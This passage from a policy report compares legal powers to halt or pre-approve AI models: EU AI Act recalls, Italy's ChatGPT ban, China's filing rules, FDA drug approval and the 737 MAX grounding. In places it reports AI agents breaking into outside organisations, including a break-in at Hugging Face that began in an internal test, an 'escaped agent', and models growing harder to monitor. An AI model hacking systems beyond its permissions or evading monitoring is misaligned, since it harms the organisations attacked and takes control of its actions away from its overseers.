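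An order to stop serving customers in Ohio would be riskier because California would be directly regulating sales outside its borders. In a 2015 case about art auctions, the Ninth Circuit held that California could not demand royalties on sales in other states just because the seller lived in California. *Ross* may have weakened that decision, but a developer would still cite it. California would have a good response if the company's staff ran the model from San Francisco, but a weaker one if the staff and servers were in Texas.

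An order confined to Californian customers would do little to protect Californians. Someone in Ohio could use the model to attack a hospital in Los Angeles, and an escaped agent could attack it from anywhere. The state would have to argue that only a wider halt could prevent serious local harm. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court asks whether the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. California would have a strong case if it could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, but a much weaker one if it relied on a general cap on research.

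Other constitutional limits would apply. A state cannot directly control the federal government's operations, so California could not order the Pentagon to stop using a model. States must also respect free-speech limits. In October, a federal appeals court paused Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images while xAI challenged it, though Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the court gave no reasons.

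California may be able to influence AI policy nationwide without regulating the whole country. The Governor of California (2026) claims that other states have copied SB 53, and New York's amendments support the claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Developers have little reason to resist this influence when the law requires disclosure, because a safety framework published for Californians is available to everyone. Audits would have a similar effect, because a developer that fixes a flaw for a Californian auditor will usually fix it for all its customers.

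A halt is different because a developer could try to block Californian users and keep serving everyone else. Estimating a user's location is much easier than establishing their nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and an order that also covered internal use would stop many of their engineers from using the model. Neither company could move those engineers to another state before an emergency ended, but a permanent cap on AI research would give both companies time and a reason to move.

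## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission already has a version of the power to shut models down that California's officials are still asking for. Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products of all kinds, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a product, as the Act uses the term, stops further supply, while recalling it also disables what customers already have. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks, but the Act does not require approval before release, so the developer chooses the launch date.

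The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the date for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had begun enforcement. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, so the Act covers Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 but not yet some older models that people still use.

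### Which models carry the extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also deal with large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable or influential, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

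Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is exceptionally safe despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

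The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, whereas US designations can stay secret.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, keeps the copy of the law cited here.

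The article is short, so most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of launch, and reports the most serious incidents within days. The company also promises to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

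That promise resembles the release ban in California's vetoed SB 1047 and has the same weakness, because the developer makes the judgement. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and need not disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let the AI Office compare companies but would not establish how much risk is too much.

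The Code also encourages slower releases. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that its guidance on reducing risk includes staging access, restricting access to vetted users and limiting the publication of weights. The article suggests that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos may show other developers how to comply.

Developers disagree about the Code, although most of the large ones signed it. Anthropic welcomed it in July 2025 as a step towards transparency. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, citing copyright rules, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Objections to copyright and disclosure rules are weak evidence that the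 safety duties are too strict, and xAI's choice suggests that at least one critic finds those duties acceptable.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law. If it provides a systemic-risk model and follows neither the Code nor a European standard, it must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more information requests.

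### From a question to a recall

The table gives the enforcement steps in the order in which the Commission would normally use them.

| Article | What can happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, alerts the AI Office to a model. | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information. | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. |
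| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model, if necessary with access to source code. | The information is insufficient to check compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate. |
| 93 | The Commission requests fixes, or asks the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. | The measure is "necessary and appropriate". |
| 101 | The Commission fines the provider. | The provider broke the rules or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently. |

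An alert under Article 90 needs a simple majority of the panel. The Commission can act without an alert, but a reasoned warning from independent scientists would help it defend a recall in court.

The Commission can skip some steps. Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate a systemic risk without first showing that the provider's documents were inadequate. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition. Read literally, Article 93 therefore lets the Commission take a model off the market without an evaluation. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and it is hard to show that a recall is necessary without good evidence about the model.

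Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights found in EU product-safety law. The authority must state its exact grounds and allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. Even the urgent procedure would have been an improvement on the June order against Anthropic.

The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Commerce ended the Fable halt with a similar agreement, but it did so by letter, and no statute set out what it could ask for.

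Although Article 93 uses the word "request", refusing one can bring a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk €600 million. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would risk only €15 million, which it might accept to stay on the market. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. The US bills on emergency shutdowns would penalize companies for each day of defiance, which puts more pressure on them to stop at once.

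### How EU courts would review a recall

The Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a hearing before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 gives the Court these wide powers only over fines. A company that wanted to overturn a recall would have to bring an ordinary action for annulment before the General Court, normally within two months. The model would stay off the market during the case unless the court's president suspended the measure, which would require the company to show a plausible case and a risk of serious harm before the court ruled. The AI Act sets no expiry date for a restriction, while an order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days unless the commerce secretary renewed it.

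It is less clear how quickly the Commission could act in an emergency. Its draft procedural rules allowed interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The final rules took effect on 10 August, but the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* does not list such measures. In any case, these rules govern proceedings that may end in a fine, and such proceedings tend to be slow. For example, the Commission opened a case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

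### What the AI Office has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a fine or a restriction under these powers. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The Hugging Face break-in gave the EU an early reason to use these powers. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, the Chinese outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

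On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the companies (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

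In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI had broken into outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

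Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The Commission has two decent replies. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. And the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models. The second reply would therefore cover a model that a developer's own engineers use for their daily work. It is weaker for a model that has only ever run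 in a test, which the exemption still seems to cover. If the courts agree that it does, the Commission could recall a model after release but might have little power over testing, the stage at which the most alarming incident of 2026 began.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen said 40 people were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

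In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use every step up to removal from the market. They noted that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which might help with verification but would require even more staff.

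### Mythos, Fable and the limits of a power to stop

In the spring, the Commission and other EU institutions sought access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to judge the danger to European networks, rather than trying to stop the model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

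ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The new powers may have helped, but they are not very well suited to getting ENISA access. Article 92 lets the AI Office obtain access to evaluate a model, but it does not entitle a cybersecurity agency to use the model to find security flaws in European power grids and hospitals. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe altogether, and the Act would then give the Commission little power over it.

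The Fable halt showed the same limit. European customers lost the model seven weeks before the Commission's powers were due to take effect, but those powers would have made no difference, because the AI Act provides no way to make a developer supply a model or to make the US government allow it.

### How Italy halted ChatGPT

European regulators had already used privacy law to stop an AI service quickly. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

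The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president issued it alone as an urgent measure, without hearing OpenAI first. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. A leak of some users' chat titles and payment details ten days before the order had added to the urgency.

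On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it used personal data and state a valid legal basis for training on it;
- let people object to that use, and have false information about them corrected or erased;
- ask users' ages when the service reopened, and submit a plan for a proper age check;
- run a public information campaign in Italy.

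ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after four weeks, although some of the conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI and its customers could tell from the Garante's list what was required for the service to return, but Anthropic's customers could not tell what was required during the Fable halt.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for the same problems and for failing to report the leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after the halt had ended. An appeal that slow can spare a company a fine, but it doesn't help while a product is off the market.

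The second order was less effective. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority banned it from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so the Garante could not stop Italians from running it on their own computers. The Garante and DeepSeek also did not negotiate a list of conditions like OpenAI's, because DeepSeek denied that it had to comply.

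Italy would find it harder to repeat the 2023 order today. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so any national authority could act against it. It has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority. Other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory, but for no more than three months. Privacy law is also a poor substitute for a safety power. None of the Garante's conditions concerned ChatGPT's capabilities, and the authority would have no grounds to intervene against a model that could design a pathogen but didn't mishandle anyone's data.

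### Do European rules delay releases?

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for AI products. The table lists some well-known cases and the reasons that companies or regulators gave.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Arrival in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator had not received the assessment it wanted. |
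| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts. |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta called the EU's regulatory environment "unpredictable". |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. |
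| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law. |

All five products were delayed, and a regulator confirmed its part in delaying Bard and Meta AI. But all five came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies and regulators cited privacy and competition laws. Meta's complaint about unpredictability was broader, but its main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' data. Sora also arrived late in Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply.

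Some of the stated reasons also deserve caution. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act when it cited that law, so it had an interest in letting customers feel the law's effects. Companies also launch products in stages for ordinary reasons, such as translation and a shortage of computing power, so the gap between two launch dates does not show how much of the delay regulation caused.

The evidence since August 2025 gives little support to the claim that the AI Act itself delays frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time, five days after the Act's new duties began. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July 2026, after an American order had made it unavailable for 18 days. ENISA waited a long time for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had decided to limit a dangerous model to chosen partners.

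However, the Act could cause delays that don't appear as a gap between European and other release dates. A developer that needs another two weeks to finish its risk report might postpone the launch everywhere instead of only in Europe. Enforcement began only four months ago, and so far the Commission has just asked questions. Developers may become more hesitant to launch in Europe if it starts evaluating models or recalls one.

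## Where approval before release is already compulsory: Chinese chatbots, medicines and aircraft

European law lets a developer release a model first and answer to officials afterwards. China requires developers of public chatbots to get official approval before release, and most countries require the same for medicines and passenger aircraft. The best evidence on how required approval changes what companies release comes from American drug regulation, whose effects economists have debated for fifty years.

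### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. In practice, this includes almost every general chatbot. Officials can suspend a service for serious violations and have foreign services blocked.

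The Measures do not expressly require a company to wait for an answer. They refer to the 2022 algorithm rules, which require a filing within ten working days after a service starts. In practice, companies wait for clearance because the register has become the licensing scheme that Loesel described. Baidu limited its Ernie Bot to people on a waiting list from March 2023 until 31 August, when it opened the chatbot to everyone after officials had cleared it. Several competitors launched theirs the same day.

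The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that only call a model already on file can use a simpler local registration. The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but lawyers who prepare filings for new models tell clients to allow several months. The administration publishes only the services it accepts, so outsiders cannot work out how many launches it has delayed or stopped.

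The pass marks come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (TC260-003, February 2024). The "T" means it is recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to meet it. The company builds banks of test questions, draws a sample from each and counts the acceptable answers.

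| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions must cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. Each of these 17 requires at least 50 questions, while the other 14, which include breaches of copyright and privacy, require at least 20 each. No category specifically covers help with biological weapons, hacking ability or escape from human control, though some dangerous answers would presumably count as promoting terrorism or as otherwise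 illegal.

A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be useless for catastrophic risks, because people can ask again. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of getting a working pathogen recipe from a model, about two-thirds of the people who tried ten times would get it.

Other parts of the standard would suit a safety regulator better. A company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything, or even everything political, because the questions the model is expected to answer include some on China's political system and history. A similar limit on false alarms could have applied to the classifier that helped to end the Fable halt. The question banks must be updated at least monthly, and the company must reassess a model after any important update, which suits a product that changes faster than legislation.

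The weakness is that companies write their own questions and do their own reassessments. Several, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, also helped write the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures in it when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

The Measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model therefore needs no filing if it is still being tested or is sold only for other businesses' internal work. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had happened in China, the filing requirement would not have covered the activity that started it.

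The duties also apply to services rather than model weights. The Measures do not mention publishing weights, and it is doubtful that offering them for download counts as providing a service. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights is responsible for it. This is a reasonable way to control what Chinese users read, but it leaves publishing the weights, the one irreversible step, largely unregulated. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks. That commitment could support tests for more serious dangers, but the law did not create any such tests.

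### How the United States approves a medicine

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said new AI models should be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The administration soon dropped the idea, but Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require similar approval.

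To get a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the agency a plan for human trials, which the FDA can change or stop. Trials usually have three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug for a stated use, and FDA staff decide whether its benefits for that use outweigh its risks.

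Congress built this system in two steps. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA at most 180 days to object. If it did not, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. It gave the FDA more control over trials and removed the time limit, so companies had to wait for approval before selling. OpenAI's June blueprint resembles the 1938 law in that it sets a deadline for government tests.

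### What the 1962 rules cost

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many there would have been without the amendments, using a model fitted to the years 1948 to 1962. The model was based on the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It projected about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

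*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), which summarizes Peltzman's work, reports that ineffective drugs' share of sales was no smaller after 1962 than before. This suggests that the missing drugs were not all useless. Peltzman concluded that the benefits patients lost far exceeded the money they saved, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His calculation left out any gain in safety.

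The model uses only 15 yearly observations, so it is weak evidence for blaming one law alone. The FDA and others replied that Peltzman had not separated the effects of regulation from other causes. One rival explanation was that researchers had already made the easy discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s.

A shortage of ideas should affect Britain as well as the United States, so comparing the two countries helps to test that explanation. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also report a study of research spending in the two countries. The cost of producing a new drug rose in both, so the easy discoveries may have been running out. But it rose more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the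 cost. Peltzman was probably right that the law did serious damage, but wrong to attribute the whole fall in new drugs to it.

Companies also changed where they launched. In 1960–62, 38 of the 57 American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, only 8 of 28 had, and 12 were not yet available to Americans. Fewer small companies introduced new drugs. The number of firms introducing at least one fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71, and the four largest firms' share of new-drug sales doubled to 49%, although their share of all drug sales barely changed.

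Opponents of AI licensing can fairly cite this record, but the steep fall in new drugs came after Congress required proof of effectiveness and closer control of trials in 1962. Safety review was already compulsory in the 1950s, under a 1938 law. It took about seven months on average, and by the end of the decade companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year. The FDA also kept thalidomide off the American market under that law. The AI bills cover whether a model is dangerous, not how well it works, so they are closer to the 1938 law. The comparison isn't perfect, since some of the 1962 controls on trials were meant to protect safety.

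### Deadlines and rushed decisions

*FDA Drug Approval*, a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that approval took about 20 months for applications submitted in 1975, with the FDA accounting for 17 of those months and the applicant for 3. The FDA's own average was 34 months because, as GAO explained, it covered everything the agency approved in 1978, including applications that had been waiting for years. A law that sets a target for reviewing AI models would need to specify which of these measures it uses.

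In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, and in return the agency committed to deciding on 90% of applications within a fixed time, which was 12 months for most drugs (later 10) and 6 months for those that met an urgent need. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They had already been falling slowly, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, estimated that the earlier trend alone would have brought them to 20.4 months. On that basis the law saved about six months per drug, with most of the improvement coming by 1997.

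Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to new drugs was worth between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. The two figures are not quite comparable, because they converted the gains from estimates of economic benefit and counted harm only from withdrawn drugs, not from those that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Still, the harm would have to be more than three times their upper limit to cancel out the lower estimate of the gains.

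Delay may also discourage research. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that every three extra months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development, on average, in a disease category. However, some diseases are harder to treat, which could both slow reviewers and deter companies.

A deadline only works if missing it has consequences. A 1984 law required the FDA to decide on generic drugs (copies of medicines whose patents have expired) within 180 days, but provided no way to enforce this. Mulligan reports that the median approval took 42 months by 2015, three years after Congress extended fees to generics. For new drugs, by contrast, the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

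That pressure may have led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues published a study finding that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to turn out unsafe. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, and a deputy director objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some errors and published corrected figures in July. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

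A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first used 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to show that deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadline, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

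Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs submitted since 1993, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a serious new warning were 3.27 times as high as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. They suspect that rushed reviewers skimp on the final stage, when they settle the label and decide how to explain a drug's risks to doctors.

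Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After addressing both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs with the most doubtful evidence, and those drugs would cause more safety problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Withdrawals are also rare, so the highest ratio probably depends on a handful of drugs.

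The rush to approve before deadlines is well established, but the extra danger is plausible and disputed. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm. An AI law could keep the deadline but let the regulator extend a review once, with written reasons, when a test has found a specific problem. This would reduce the temptation to approve a model without proper scrutiny.

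### Is a model like a medicine?

Hassett's phrase "proven safe" is too strong even for medicines. The FDA approves a drug when it decides that the benefits justify the known risks, and by Carpenter's corrected figures, about one in thirteen approved drugs later had a severe safety problem. The agency can accept that risk because it keeps monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and companies report bad reactions, and a 2007 law expanded safety monitoring and let the FDA require further studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, set out to measure whether that law changed how often or how quickly the agency acts, which was still poorly understood. If the results of monitoring are hard to judge for medicines, they will be harder to judge for AI, where incident reporting has barely begun.

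The most useful feature to borrow from drug regulation is the burden of proof, which falls on the company that wants to sell the drug. It has to produce the evidence under a plan the regulator has seen in advance. Londoño also credits the FDA with tying its decisions to specific risks on technical grounds. By contrast, Tech Policy Press points out that a model given to the National Security Agency for classified evaluation and then released has not passed a safety review.

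The tests themselves transfer much less well to AI models. A drug is a fixed chemical that the FDA approves for particular uses, so a trial can measure how often it harms the kind of patient who will take it. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and its developer may change the model or its safeguards within weeks. Some users also spend days looking for a jailbreak, while patients don't try to make a pill dangerous. Testers would learn very little from a trial of 3,000 ordinary users about what the most determined user could achieve, and that person could harm people who had never used the model.

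A 14-month review would outlast the commercial life of many models, and people would lose the benefits of each one in the meantime, just as the patients in Peltzman's study lost drugs they never heard of. But a company can recall a bad drug from pharmacies, and copying it takes a factory, whereas anyone can copy published weights by downloading them. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weakest for hosted ones, which both China's rules and Executive Order 14409 concentrate on.

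### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Anthropic modeled the testing regime it proposed in June on aviation instead. In some ways aviation is a better comparison, because an airliner is a complicated machine full of software, and its manufacturer understands it far better than any official can.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. A manufacturer can have a new version approved as an amendment to an older design, and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. Boeing used that route for the 737 MAX, which it derived from a 1960s airliner.

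The easier route influenced what Boeing built. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading, and got the FAA to agree to leave it out of the pilots' manual. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

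On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

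China grounded the MAX the next day, followed by European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA acted when satellite tracking, supported by evidence from the wreckage, showed that the Ethiopian plane had flown much like the Lion Air one. Two similar disasters within five months justified a halt before they had been fully explained.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It had published the proposed fixes for comment first. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its airline had to:

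- install software that compares both sensors, acts only once per incident and leaves pilots able to override it;
- correct the wiring and the warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers;
- train its pilots in a simulator.

Regulators outside the United States made their own decisions about the Boeing 737 MAX. The European Union cleared the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Likewise, the EU might not accept a US decision to clear an AI model for release.

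An AI regulator would also have to rely on developers' employees, or on private auditors like those in the FRONTIER Act, so it could learn from how delegation failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The most helpful rule would have required Boeing to go back to the regulator whenever a safety-critical part changed after its assessment. A similar rule for AI would cover new safeguards, new tools and further training.

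Regulators should also expect developers to describe more of their models as updates if a new model needs a full review and an update does not. China's duty to reassess after "important" changes could lead to similar disputes about which changes are important. A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by looking at how much test results have changed, whatever the developer calls the new version.

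Aviation's numerical safety limits are harder to apply to AI. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. They can attempt this estimate because they know how often sensors fail and how many hours planes fly. The forecast of 15 crashes was rough, but it gave officials a figure they could have acted on sooner. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI agents, whose behaviour changes with each model and each set of tools.

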